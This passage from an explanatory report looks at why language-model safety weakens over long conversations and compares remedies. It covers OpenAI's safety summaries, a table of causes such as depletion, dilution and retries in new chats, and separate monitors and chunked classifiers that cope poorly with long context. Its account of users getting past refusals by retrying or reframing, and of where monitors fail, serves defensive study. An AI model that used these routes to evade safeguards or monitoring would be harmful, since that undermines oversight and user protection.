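OpenAI designed the tests around cases where the earlier context mattered, so the tests can't show how common such failures are. It also trained the model to use the summaries, so the summaries alone may not account for the whole gain. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters because a mistaken summary could make ChatGPT treat an innocent user as dangerous. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

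### Choosing a remedy

The explanations lead to different remedies, and a remedy for one cause can make another worse.

| Suspected cause | Remedy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Depletion | Remove old refusals or start a fresh conversation | Old refusals make many models firmer |
| Dilution | Shorten the context or repeat the rules | Shortening may remove warning signs |
| Reinterpretation | Judge the request in light of the whole conversation | The model can't easily verify what the user has claimed |
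| Independent retries | Limit attempts and train on requests that sometimes succeed | A user can often try again in a new chat |

Starting a new conversation is the simplest remedy. It suits a customer moving on to a new task. It is a poor choice for someone in crisis, because it also removes the earlier messages that gave the model reason to be cautious. It doesn't help against independent retries, where each new chat gives the user another chance to get past the refusal.

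Removing only the refusals would be a more precise remedy for depletion, but it would probably have made most of the models Sun and colleagues tested less safe.

Reminders are easy to insert and leave the conversation intact, but developers can't add rules without limit. Eliav gave five models between 10 and 160 simple writing rules at once. By 80 rules, no model ever followed the whole list. Moving the rules between the system prompt and the user's message helped some models and hurt others, so a developer would have to test where a reminder works best. A reminder also does little if the model can still recall the rule but treats the user's purpose as grounds for an exception.

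That problem calls for a judgement about the whole conversation because, as OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains, a message can seem harmless alone but form part of a worrying pattern. The company could assign this judgement to the chat model or to a separate monitor. A monitor has the advantage of not having to be helpful to the user, but it still has to cope with the length of the conversation, which the classifiers in *LongGuard* handled badly.

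Chen and colleagues improved detection by splitting long text into pieces and checking each one, which raised the average performance of six classifiers by 22% across five benchmarks. This method should work well when one message contains something clearly harmful, but less well when the harm becomes apparent only from several messages together, because each piece may look innocent. A monitor could instead extract possible warning signs from each piece and judge them together with the latest request, much as safety summaries do across separate chats. Its success would depend on whether the first step recognised which details might matter later.
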